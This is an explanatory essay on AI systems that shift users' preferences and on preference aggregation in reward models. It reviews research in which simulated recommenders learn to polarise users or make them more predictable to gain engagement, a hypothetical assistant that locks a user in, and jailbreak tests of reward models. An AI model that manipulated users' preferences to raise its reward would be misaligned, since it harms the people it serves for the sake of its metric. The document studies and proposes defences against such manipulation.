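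Even Diana's case is arguable, since she may have good reasons for wanting an evening off. Optimising for a privileged reward can also drive a person away from the state it privileges, as happens when an assistant serves Derek's ambition.

The last objective, Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability (ParetoUD), requires agreement across preference states instead of choosing an authority. A policy is unambiguously desirable if its expected total rating is at least as high as that of doing nothing under every reachable preference state. Among the policies that pass, the agent picks one that no other passing policy can beat under one preference state without scoring lower under another.

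Carroll and colleagues took the idea from game theory, where a deal is "individually rational" if nobody would be better off staying out of it. Here it means that no version of the person would have been better off without the agent. The test never compares scores between preference states, so it does not matter if one state gives higher scores to everything.

This approach works well for Taylor, who cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would prefer being a cook after becoming one, and would prefer being a teacher after becoming one. But every version of Taylor agrees that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so the agent may encourage either career. The approach does not help Diana, because her tired self vetoes the nudge.

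### Undesirable influence or near-inaction

The recommendations below assume Bob starts out sceptical, Diana starts out tired, and each example lasts at least three steps. When several policies tie, Carroll and colleagues list the least desirable one.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Convert him | Leave him alone | Nudge her |
| Final | Convert him | Urge him on until just before the end | Nudge her |
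| Initial | Leave him alone | Urge him on | Leave her alone |
| Natural-shift | Leave him alone | Urge him on | Leave her alone |
| Constrained real-time | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Leave her alone |
| Myopic | Leave him alone | Urge him on | Leave her alone |
| Privileged | Depends on the state chosen | Depends on the state chosen | Depends on the state chosen |
| ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Leave her alone |

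An assistant that optimises for final reward treats Derek oddly. It stops encouraging him at the last step so that his ambition returns in time for him to look back with approval on his years as a poet.

Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD are sure to leave both Bob and Derek alone, but they also leave Diana on the couch. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers can either accept only clear improvements, and risk an agent that does almost nothing, or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable, and risk getting that wrong.

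The examples give more support to the cautious side of this trade-off. In the researchers' assessment of five cases, ParetoUD never does anything clearly undesirable. They rate leaving Diana alone as roughly acceptable and find it hard to say whether nudging her is acceptable. The case against the cautious objectives therefore depends mostly on the fact that people use tutors, trainers and therapy chatbots because they want to change.

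### How much rests on the examples

The examples are tiny, and the researchers chose the ratings themselves. But lowering Bob's rating of conversion below −100, as a critic might suggest if conversion is really so bad for him, would only delay the problem. At −1,000, converting him would still increase the total real-time reward, though it would take 13 steps instead of 3. Bob could make his objection grow with the number of steps, but his converted self could raise his own ratings in response, and the escalation would never end.

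The examples also assume that the agent knows every rating and how its actions will change the person. Real agents have to estimate both. Carroll and colleagues argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because the problem remains even with perfect knowledge. They are right that the problem exists, but their argument leaves open how often it arises. Normative ambiguity may be rare in errands like booking a flight, where every version of Alice wants the correct day, and common in a feed, where almost any choice of posts could shift someone's interests or politics a little.

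The choice also depends on what counts as a preference state. Methods that learn rewards from people's answers tend to mix lasting values with hunger, mood and mistaken beliefs. Carroll and colleagues think that being full after breakfast should generally not count as a change in someone's reward function, but they doubt that anyone can reliably separate such factors from lasting values. If a designer fails to do so, ParetoUD will reject an option that conflicts with even a passing mood.

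Bob's case may also seem clearer than it should because conspiracy theories are usually false. A designer could rate each step by what Bob would want if his beliefs were accurate. This is a form of privileged reward, so it still involves a judgement, but evidence can support that judgement. This approach would not settle Derek's case, because he could know all the facts about a poet's life and still want it beforehand and dislike it afterwards.

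### What it means to do nothing

Defining influence in this model requires a baseline policy of doing nothing. An agent influences someone if it changes the probabilities of their future preference states from what they would have been under that baseline. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy for it influences the person.

For a personal trainer, doing nothing could mean sending no messages. For a feed, it might mean a blank page, a chronological list or a competitor's app. Carroll and colleagues use news as the default in their clickbait example and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. Chronological order is not neutral either, since it increased untrustworthy posts in Facebook's 2020 experiment.

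ParetoUD is meant to guarantee that the agent makes nobody worse off, but the choice of baseline can reverse its recommendation. Suppose that without the new system Bob would use an existing feed that always shows him conspiracy theories. The converted Bob gives that feed the highest possible total, 300 over three steps. Any policy that withheld even one would get a lower total from him and fail the test, so the new system would have to keep showing them and continue the existing harm.

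Kanwal and Tran say of their own proposals that a baseline without intervention helps to limit manipulation but is inadequate when someone's existing preferences come from addiction, discrimination or violence. They suggest choosing the baseline to suit the setting. An educational assistant, for example, might be compared with a human tutor.

### A veto for every reachable self

Sceptical Bob's objection to conspiracy theories seems to justify giving him a veto, but it is less clear why the converted Bob should have one too. The converted Bob would exist only if the system created him, yet he counts as reachable because the system could do so. An agent with more ways of changing people can reach more preference states, so making it more capable may add vetoes against useful things it could already do.

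However, a preference state that the person aspires to but could never reach is not counted. If Alice wishes she felt no pull towards fast food, but nothing the assistant did could remove that pull, the assistant ignores the preferences she would have without it. Including such states would require the designer to decide which ideals to admit.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a narrower test for nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices without forcing them. As Carroll and colleagues describe it, the test requires the person to judge the nudge beneficial both before and after, whereas under ParetoUD every other version of the person that might have existed must also judge it beneficial. Pettigrew distinguishes what people value at one moment from their overall judgement, which also gives weight to what they value at other times. Diana might hate the nudge this evening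 and still approve of it overall. Sceptical Bob would probably not approve of his conversion by either measure. The test can therefore treat the two cases differently, but only by using information that their momentary ratings leave out.

### When a change of preferences is legitimate

Pettigrew's test is about the change from one version of a person to another, rather than which version is right. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann argues that some changes in people's values are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. Optimising real-time or final reward can cause illegitimate changes, as it does with Bob, while optimising initial reward can prevent legitimate ones by locking in views he would have outgrown. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* develops this argument at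 greater length. It is difficult to say which changes are legitimate.

Asking the person afterwards whether they are better off is not enough. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein suggested in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if people later judge that it left them better off. Bob's conversion would pass this test, because the converted Bob would say he was better off.

Another possibility is to compromise between selves. Pettigrew has argued that people facing choices that will change them should maximise a weighted average of the utilities of their different selves. Suppose an agent did this for Bob and gave his converted self a weight of w. Per step, the two policies would be worth:

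show conspiracy theories: 100w − 100(1 − w)

do nothing: −100w + 10(1 − w)

Showing them scores higher whenever w is above about 0.35. Equal weights would therefore favour converting Bob, partly because his converted self gives more extreme ratings. A designer could prevent this by giving the converted Bob a low weight, but would first have to decide that his new preferences were less legitimate. Other philosophers doubt that such choices have any rational basis. Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued in 2006 that a big decision can change the standards someone would use to judge it.

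The way a preference changed may be better evidence that it is legitimate than how strongly the person now holds it. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) applies this idea to moral judgements that shift over time. Training should give people's later answers more weight if they changed because people worked out what they think, but should use methods that resist noise if the answers vary at random. Either process could produce the same sequence of answers, so a developer needs to know something about why they changed.

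Kanwal and Tran propose limits on how an agent may change someone. They criticise ParetoUD because it would often recommend inaction, and they treat influence on preferences as unavoidable. Their agent tries to improve the person's well-being over time, subject to five constraints:

- Inner coherence limits how much conflict the agent may create between someone's wants, goals, identity and values.
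- Reflective endorsement limits how much the person would object to what happened when looking back.
- Bounded influence limits how far the agent may move the person's preferences from a baseline.
- Epistemic integrity forbids the agent from making the factual beliefs behind those preferences less accurate, on average.
- Empowerment tells the agent to keep the person's options open when it is unsure what they want.

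An agent that used only reflective endorsement would approve Bob's conversion, because that criterion relies on his final preferences. Bounded influence might prevent the conversion, but a limit strict enough to protect Bob would also stop the trainer from energising Diana if the two changes were equally large. The agent could use epistemic integrity to distinguish the two cases, because Bob acquires false beliefs and Diana need not. For Derek, an agent guided by empowerment might favour his taking an evening class over leaving his job.

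The formulas need more work. Kanwal and Tran describe one bound as limiting the speed of change, but as written it limits only the distance from the baseline at any moment, so a person could move that whole distance in a single step. Their measure also compares average preferences, so an agent that was equally likely to push someone to either of two opposite extremes could appear to have no influence. The comparison in the DR-MDP uses the full set of probabilities and would detect this influence. Kanwal and Tran also do not specify the limits or how to measure well-being, so a developer could not yet train an agent on their proposal.

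People's general views on influence offer some guidance. In the survey reported in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), the most disliked behaviour was AI actively advancing a position and trying to influence users, which 18% of respondents opposed. Many of those opposed wanted AI to leave decisions to people, or worried about bias. But someone could hold that view and still want a trainer they had chosen to push them to exercise.

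On a rested morning, Diana could tell the trainer to nudge her that evening even if she objects. The DR-MDP can represent this wish only indirectly, through her ratings of nudges, and Carroll and colleagues suggest extending it so that people can rate changes in their own preferences. An advance request would distinguish Diana from Bob, who never asked anyone to convert him.

Alice also made an advance request and then withdrew it. She could have decided beforehand how withdrawals should work. For example, changes could take effect only the next day, as changes to the time limits did in Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment. She could then change her mind about fast food at any time, but the agent would not act on the change until the day after, too late for that night's burger.

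## What a longer planning horizon does to the user

Whichever version of a person an agent serves, how far ahead it plans also affects what it does to them. Suppose an agent can follow either of two policies. Policy A earns a reward of 1 at every step. Policy B earns −2 at each of the first three steps and 2 at every step after that. With a discount factor of γ, their returns are:

A: 1/(1 − γ)

B: −2(1 + γ + γ²) + 2γ³/(1 − γ) = (4γ³ − 2)/(1 − γ)

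B has the higher return only if 4γ³ is greater than 3, so γ must be above about 0.909. At γ = 0.9, A is worth 10 and B about 9.2, so the agent picks A. At γ = 0.95, A is worth 20 and B about 28.6, so it picks B. An agent that sums undiscounted rewards over a fixed number of steps picks B if that number is at least 13.

Now suppose that each step is a week, the agent is Alice's assistant, and A is its usual help with ordering dinner. At least three stories fit the rewards for B:

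- Alice benefits. The assistant gets her to cook for herself. She finds this tiring for three weeks and gives poor ratings, then starts to enjoy the food and feel healthier.
- Alice's preferences change. The assistant spends three weeks playing down her worries about her health, which irritates her. Once she has stopped worrying, she gives every takeaway a high rating.
- Only the company benefits. Here the reward depends on how much she uses the assistant. For three weeks it moves her recipes, accounts and calendar into its own system, and she uses it less because things keep going wrong. After that she uses it every day, because leaving would mean starting again, but she likes it less than before.

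The agent receives the same rewards in all three stories, so the returns are the same at every γ. Raising γ enough to make the cooking lessons worthwhile for the agent also makes the other two plans worthwhile. The rewards leave out the information needed to tell the plans apart, such as Alice's health, what she thought of the plan beforehand, and whether she would stay if leaving were easy.

### Three effects of looking further ahead

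Some researchers have recommended short planning horizons to prevent manipulation, and others have recommended long ones. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects of the horizon.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes 50 steps to change someone's mind, an agent trained on 20-step episodes never completes the change, so it cannot learn that doing so would increase its reward.

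A longer horizon also gives later rewards more time to make up for the initial loss from influencing the user. For example, converting Bob to conspiracy theories yields a real-time reward of 0 over two steps, compared with 20 for leaving him alone, and becomes the better choice only at three steps.

But a longer horizon can also let the agent account for delayed harms. If influencing people eventually makes them less satisfied, and their ratings reflect this, an agent that plans far enough ahead will avoid influencing them that way.

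One of Carroll and colleagues' examples combines all three effects. Leaving a person alone gives a reward of 1 per step. Changing the person's preferences takes two steps, each with a reward of −10. After that, the rewards are 9, 8, 7 and so on.

| Horizon in steps | Return from leaving the person alone | Return from influence | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Too short to change the person | Leave alone |
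| 5 | 5 | 4 | Leave alone |
| 6 | 6 | 10 | Influence |
| 15 | 15 | 19 | Influence |
| 16 | 16 | 15 | Leave alone |

Influence is therefore the best policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A designer who knew these numbers could choose a safe horizon, but a real feed offers many kinds of influence at once, each optimal over its own range of horizons. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender whose designers lengthen its horizon to get rid of clickbait, but the longer horizon lets it learn to make people addicted. They also construct an artificial case in which the best policy keeps alternating between influence and inaction with each added step, however long the horizon becomes.

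### A theorem about long horizons

In one class of cases, a long enough horizon always favours influence. The theorem that Carroll and colleagues prove has these conditions:

- The number of states and actions is finite, and chance plays no part.
- The person has two possible preference states and starts in the first.
- The agent can move the person into the second by taking a particular action in a situation it is able to reach. Nothing can move the person back.
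- The agent maximises real-time reward without discounting.
- After the change, some policy earns more per step in the long run than any policy could earn without the change.

If all of these hold, then at every sufficiently long horizon, every optimal policy changes the person.

The proof works because the loss from the change is fixed while the gain keeps growing. Suppose the change loses the agent 50 points in total and then brings in an extra 0.1 per step. The agent recovers the loss after 500 steps and has a net gain from then on. If the agent discounts future points, the gain may never make up for the loss. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, an extra 0.1 per step forever is worth only about 1 point today, and γ has to be about 0.998 for it to be worth 50.

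The theorem covers good changes as well as bad ones. For example, a piano teacher whose pupil comes to love practising could meet its conditions. As always with real-time reward, the extra reward may also mean only that the changed person rates everything higher.

Real people don't fit the theorem's conditions well, because they change gradually, partly by chance, and often change back. However, a system can still benefit from influencing users when those conditions don't hold. The theorem does not cover Bob, for example, because he returns to his natural state whenever the system leaves him alone, but a long horizon still favours converting him. The theorem is more useful for explaining why long horizons tend to favour influence than for predicting what any particular feed will do.

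### Clickbait and the case against short horizons

Making the horizon as short as possible can fail to protect the user, as Carroll and colleagues show with clickbait. A misleading headline gets a good response straight away, but the user then trusts the feed less.

Suppose, for illustration, that a trusting user gives news a reward of 2 and clickbait a reward of 3. Clickbait leaves her disillusioned, so she gives the next item 0 if it is news and −1 if it is more clickbait. One news item restores her trust. An agent that looks only one step ahead alternates between clickbait and news, and averages 1.5 per step. Showing her only news would average 2.

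Looking two steps ahead is enough to fix this. Clickbait followed by news earns 3, while news followed by clickbait earns 5, so the agent starts with news. If it replans after each item, each new plan starts with news, so it never shows the clickbait. But if the episode has a fixed end, the best plan still finishes with clickbait, because nothing afterwards counts.

The longer horizon helps because the user's disillusionment lowers later rewards. If the reward were clicks, and she kept clicking just as often while trusting the feed less, the harm would not lower the reward over a horizon of any length.

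### Simulated users who become easier to please

Before the theorem, researchers had used simulations to study whether learning systems would discover this kind of influence. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examined systems that change the data they will later receive. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by making better predictions or by making its users more predictable, either by changing their interests or by driving away the people whose clicks are hard to predict.

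They first tested whether a system meant to be short-sighted really is. An agent played a game against its own past choices, cooperating or defecting at each step. Defecting raised its reward by 0.5 immediately but lowered it by 1 at the next step. An agent with γ = 0 should ignore the later loss and defect, and agents trained in the ordinary way did so.

The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each agent still had γ = 0, but with large populations the agents often cooperated. Agents that had happened to cooperate were doing better when the copies were chosen, so selection favoured the long-term gain that each agent's own training left out. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, could also fail by cooperating, even without population-based training. With γ =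 0, it kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It mostly repeated its previous action, so when it cooperated it was usually also receiving the benefits of earlier cooperation, which made cooperating look better than it was.

Cooperating is harmless in this game, but an agent can also give up immediate reward to change a user's interests and earn more later. In a second experiment, a simulated news recommender predicted which type of article each user would click and put that type at the top. Seeing an article increased a user's interest in its topic. Groups that liked the top articles visited more often, and other groups visited less. Across 20 trials, population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, and typically only one type remained after a few hundred steps.

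Krueger and colleagues built these shifts into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that the training method can enlarge them. The effect also depended on the model's accuracy. Below about 60%, population-based training changed users less than ordinary training did.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) studies an agent designed to plan ahead. The agent makes 30 recommendations to a simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and is rewarded for clicks. A strongly left-wing user initially clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Seeing right-wing posts makes her more likely to click on left-wing ones, up to a maximum of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on studies in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation.

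They trained the agent with Q-learning on five users, two on the left, two on the right and one in the centre. It learned a plan with three stages for left-wing users:

1. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed them mostly centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed what kind of user they were.
2. In the second quarter, it showed them mostly right-wing posts, although they rarely clicked on these.
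3. In the second half, it showed them mostly left-wing posts, which they were now more likely to click.

The agent did the reverse with right-wing users. It could not polarise the centrist, so it matched that user's tastes. The same stages appeared with users who were not part of the agent's training.

The plan needs a long session to work. By a rough calculation, the agent loses about 2.4 clicks by showing the strongly left-wing user eight right-wing posts instead of left-wing ones. If those posts raised her click rate to the 75% maximum, the agent would need seven left-wing posts to recover the loss, and it has about 15 posts left to show. In a session of ten posts, it would have only two left.

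Polarising people gained the agent surprisingly little. A simple recommender that chose at random for the first third of the session, then kept recommending the source with the highest click rate, did about as well. The comparison is imperfect because some of the simple recommender's random choices would have polarised users too. Despite the small gain, the agent learned essentially the same plan each time the researchers retrained it.

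*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared recommenders with short and long horizons. It represented each simulated user's preferences as a direction on a circle, which started at around 130 degrees. The users gradually came to prefer what they expected the feed to offer. Their choices were also more predictable when their preferences lay in some parts of the circle than in others, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting their preferences to those parts.

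The long-horizon recommender moved users' preferences far from where they started and gathered them in one small region. The short-horizon recommender had a similar but weaker effect. Planning ahead raised engagement by 31%, from 5.71 to 7.49 per user. But when the researchers rated the same choices by users' original preferences, planning ahead lowered the score from 1.99 to −0.08, so users were engaging more with things that would originally have had almost no value to them.

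The researchers chose the simulation so that manipulating people would be rewarded, and they acknowledge that this will not be true everywhere. All three papers show that learning systems can find manipulative strategies where they exist, but not how often they exist in real products.

### How much field evidence there is

There is much less evidence from real users. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable or manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. Two years later, Carroll and colleagues still considered it an open question whether real recommenders trained with reinforcement learning learn to exert harmful long-term influence on users.

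Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube's test of a longer planning horizon was successful. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, which it thought raised immediate engagement but lowered it over time. The result supports the idea that a longer horizon can reveal delayed harms, but it leaves open whether the new recommender changed viewers' preferences in other ways.

Other field experiments show that feeds can influence people, but none of them varied the planning horizon. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment with 689,003 Facebook users, in which changing what people saw shifted the emotions they expressed. They also cite a randomised study from before the 2018 US elections, in which people who gave up Facebook became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being.

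Kuaishou's live test of RLUR involved a long horizon, but RLUR also had a different reward from the system it replaced. To isolate the effect of the horizon, a company would have to randomly assign users to recommenders that differed only in their horizon, then track the users' preferences as well as their clicks.

### Keeping the horizon short

The simplest proposed limit is a planning horizon too short for the agent to gain from manipulation. In the opening example, any γ below about 0.909 rules out both policy B and the cooking lessons.

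To choose the cut-off, a designer has to know how soon each harmful kind of influence increases the agent's reward, and be sure that none does so before the cut-off. Clickbait increases reward immediately. Harm can also build up slowly from many short-sighted choices. Kanwal and Tran give the example of a recommender that maximises immediate enjoyment by showing more and more short, stimulating content, which may gradually shorten people's attention spans.

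Krueger and colleagues' results suggest that setting γ to 0 may not make a system short-sighted. A company might train a recommender to optimise only for the next click, test several versions for three months, and keep the one with the highest retention. That choice would favour versions that happened to change users in profitable ways, even though none was trained to do so.

Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this with "context swapping", which rotates agents through separate copies of the environment. By the time an agent's efforts to change one group of users produce a benefit, the agent has moved to another copy, and a different agent gets the benefit. In the game, context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen with ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20% in some small populations. The method did not work well in the news simulation.

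### Penalising shifts away from a baseline

Another approach lets the agent plan ahead but makes it costly to change people. In their 2022 simulation, Carroll and colleagues defined two baselines they considered relatively safe. One was the user's initial preferences. The other was the preferences she would have developed with a recommender that chose at random, which they used as an approximation to having no recommender. They called these her natural preferences. The agent then maximised the sum over time of

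value to her now + ν₁ × value by her initial preferences + ν₂ × value by her natural preferences

where ν₁ and ν₂ set the weight of each baseline. Suppose a user has come to value conspiracy videos at 8, but would have valued them at −5 initially and −3 after a random feed. With both weights set to 1, showing her such a video earns 8 − 5 − 3 = 0, so the agent gains nothing from having changed her.

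The table shows the results per user, with equal weights on the three terms:

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short horizon, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender left users much closer to where they would otherwise have been. Engagement fell by 30%, to less than the short-sighted recommender achieved without a penalty. The researchers describe this loss as slight, but a company would need a strong reason to accept it.

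A real system cannot observe users' preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues trained a model to infer them from 10,000 simulated histories and predict how they would change under a new recommender. When used in place of the true preferences, the model still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one. However, it overestimated the value of the unpenalised recommender's choices, and this was the recommender that most needed monitoring. Measured by natural preferences, the model's estimate was 2.05, while the true value was −1.09.

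The method needs a correct account of how preferences lead to choices, and past data from a wide enough variety of recommenders. It also needs a baseline, but even a random feed influences the user. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out a related problem with rewarding an agent according to a separate model of the user's preferences. If someone becomes interested in politics for her own reasons and the model fails to capture the change, the recommender will keep showing her too little politics.

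Penalties of this kind also discourage good changes. If a listener discovers opera through a recommender and loves it, the agent is still penalised for recommending it, because the penalty is based on her initial preferences. And an agent will still change people's preferences if the gain in engagement outweighs the penalty.

The formula also misses some changes because it applies only to items the user chooses. Suppose someone likes jazz and political news equally, and a feed shows her nothing but jazz until she loses interest in politics. She still values jazz as much as before, so the penalty is zero.

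### Giving no credit for changed preferences

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove the agent's incentive to change people instead of penalising it for doing so. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. Someone's political beliefs might be an example.

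The designer first draws a causal diagram, with arrows leading from the agent's action to everything it affects and from there to the reward. The agent gets credit only for effects that reach the reward without passing through the delicate part. If that part is the user's preferences, the agent evaluates an action as follows:

1. It predicts how the user's preferences would develop if it took a default action now, such as doing nothing.
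2. It predicts the other consequences of the action it is considering, given how it expects to behave later.
3. It adds up the rewards that those consequences would bring if the user had the preferences predicted under the default action.

In the story where the assistant plays down Alice's health worries, the later rewards come only because she has stopped worrying. The calculation holds her worries fixed, so those rewards disappear and policy A scores best at every γ. The cooking lessons keep their value only if it comes from Alice's new skill, not from her learning to like vegetables.

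The designer has to decide what is delicate, choose a default action, and supply the causal model. Experiments can provide all the necessary numbers only for effects over a single step. The calculation combines what happens after a recommendation with the preferences Alice would have had without it. No experiment can put her in both situations at once, so the designer has to assume how one affects the other.

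An agent with no reason to change people may still change them by accident. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that accidental influence is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and are influenced in many directions, but they know of no general way to prove stability. Carroll and colleagues doubt that many real settings are stable, citing Farquhar and colleagues' simulated recommender as evidence.

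A different weakness appears with clickbait if the designer classes the user's trust in the feed as delicate. The agent then evaluates each item as if she still had the trust she would have had without clickbait. In the earlier example, it therefore values clickbait at 3 every time and shows nothing else. Carroll and colleagues find the same failure when they apply natural-shift reward to their clickbait example, and they class path-specific objectives as a similar approach. The designer could instead treat trust as an ordinary part of the world, so that the agent takes any loss of trust into account, but this would also give the agent a reason to manipulate it.

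### An influence budget

The bounded-influence constraint that Kanwal and Tran propose works as a budget. Let Δ(t) be the distance, at step t, between the person's average preference state under the agent's policy and under a baseline policy. The agent must satisfy two limits:

total: Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

per step: Δ(t) ≤ δ_max for every t

Here B is the total budget, T is the last step, and δ_max is the largest distance allowed at any one time. Unlike a penalty, a cap holds no matter how much the agent would gain by exceeding it.

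A lasting change counts towards the total again at every step. If the budget B is 10, a permanent shift of 0.5 uses it up in 20 steps, whereas a shift of 2 that wears off after four steps uses only 8. Over 200 steps, a permanent shift can be no larger than 0.05. A fixed budget therefore becomes stricter as the horizon grows, which helps offset the growing incentive to influence people.

The drawback is that the budget restricts lasting changes most, including good ones. An AI tutor that gives a pupil a lifelong interest in chemistry would keep using up the budget for as long as that interest was counted. Using a human tutor as the baseline helps only if the human tutor would have inspired the same interest. A designer could instead increase B in proportion to the horizon, but then the limit would no longer become stricter as the horizon grew.

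To apply either limit, a designer must predict a person's preferences under both policies and decide how to measure the distance between them. Kanwal and Tran leave the measure, the baseline and the sizes of B and δ_max open. If preferences cannot be observed, they suggest comparing what people would choose in the same situation under each policy, but this brings back the problem of inferring what people want from their behaviour.

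Preference budgets and shift penalties would also do little to protect Alice in the story in which only the company benefits. The assistant makes it hard for her to leave but doesn't change what she wants, so there may be no shift to measure. A path-specific objective could help if the designer classed her ability to leave as delicate too, but they would have to think of that in advance.

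## Pooling the preferences of people who disagree

Most AI assistants serve many people, and developers usually train them on a pooled reward, meaning one reward model fitted to feedback from many people with no record of who gave it. The model gives each answer a single score even when those people disagree.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the rater's identity, their mood and the instructions they were given, so hidden context can also make one person's judgements conflict.

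In one hypothetical example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college. Most customers have high incomes and would rather read about something else, so the assistant learns to mention the grant less often. This is slightly more convenient for most students, but others may never find out how they could afford college.

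### Ranking answers by how often they win

Suppose 80% of the students have high incomes. Answer A leaves out the grant and answer B includes it. The table shows each answer's utility, meaning how much it is worth to a student on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | High-income students (80%) | Low-income students (20%) | Mean utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Answer B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.92 |

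If every student picks the answer they value more, A wins 80% of the comparisons. Bradley-Terry training then scores A above B by ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39, so the assistant learns to give A, although B has the higher mean utility. The comparisons show that high-income students prefer A, but not how little they would lose by getting B.

With more answers, training ranks them by Borda count, as Siththaranjan and colleagues prove. This is a voting rule named after the 18th-century French scholar Jean-Charles de Borda. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of this research, give a short proof. When training has reached the lowest possible loss, every answer y satisfies

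average of 1/(1 + exp(−[r(y) − r(z)])) over the answers z = average share of comparisons y actually wins

The left side is the reward model's predicted win rate for y, which rises with the score r(y). An answer that wins more often must therefore have a higher score.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real reward models score answers by features that many answers share. The survey describes cases in which such a model ranks one answer below another even though every rater prefers the first.

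Borda count tends to favour compromises, but the result also depends on which other answers people happen to compare. For example, raters might compare a favourable, a balanced and a critical summary of a tax plan. The 51% who support the plan rank the summaries in that order, and the other 49% rank them in reverse. The favourable summary wins 51% of its comparisons on average, the balanced one 50% and the critical one 49%.

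If a clumsy paraphrase of the balanced summary is added, and everyone ranks it just below the original, the balanced summary beats it every time. The balanced summary's average rises to 67% and it takes first place, though nobody has changed their mind about the other three answers. Language models produce many near-copies like this. One proposed remedy gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others.

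Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooling ranks answers by mean utility if disagreement is random and follows the same pattern for every answer, and some mild conditions hold. Without assumptions like these, no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone. They also warn that giving full weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so a rule that discounts strong preferences is sometimes safer.

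### Why raters may misreport

The tax example also shows how raters can gain by lying. If all the plan's supporters claimed to prefer the paraphrase to the balanced summary, the balanced summary's average would fall from 67% to about 50%. The favourable summary, which the supporters wanted, would win again with 51%.

This works because the balanced summary's score depends on how it ranks against the paraphrase, and the supporters do not mind which of the two ranks higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that voting researchers have long known that Borda count gives people a reason to misreport their preferences.

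A paid rater who will never use the assistant has little to gain from giving false ratings. Users who expect their feedback to change the product have more to gain, as does a campaign group that can coordinate its members' ratings. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Kleine Buening and colleagues that uses the median of several fitted reward models so that raters gain little from false ratings.

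### Detecting disagreement

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, is a way to find out how much disagreement a pooled reward conceals. Instead of a single score, the model gives each answer a probability distribution of scores. In one version, this is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the model is fitted using

P(A preferred to B) = Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)]

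where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A larger σ brings the probability closer to one half, so training can raise σ for answers that get inconsistent results. Collecting more data does not make σ vanish, because it represents hidden context and not a shortage of comparisons.

The researchers summarise the whole dataset with

r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within each answer's distribution)

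An r² of 1 means the answers explain all the variation in scores, and lower values mean hidden context explains more of it.

They tested the method on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which half the comparisons record which answer is more helpful and half record which is less harmful. With the normal version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined. The method detected the conflict without information about which instructions each rater had followed.

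The researchers then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. Another version of distributional preference learning, which assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores, did so for 32.1% when the researchers used its mean scores. The figure fell to 13.4% when they used the 1st percentile of each answer's score distribution instead. This version was 66.2% accurate at judging helpfulness on harmless prompts, versus 68.2% for the ordinary model.

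These figures describe the reward models' scores, not the behaviour of chatbots trained with those models. In addition, the conflict was between two sets of instructions, and such a conflict may be easier to detect than one between groups of users.

In the student example, judging answers by their lowest scores would favour B, which scores at least 0.9 with everyone, over A, which scores zero with some. But the model would first have to learn those scores. The comparisons between A and B show only that A wins 80% of the time, and many different pairs of score distributions would produce that result.

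### How much average utility pooling can lose

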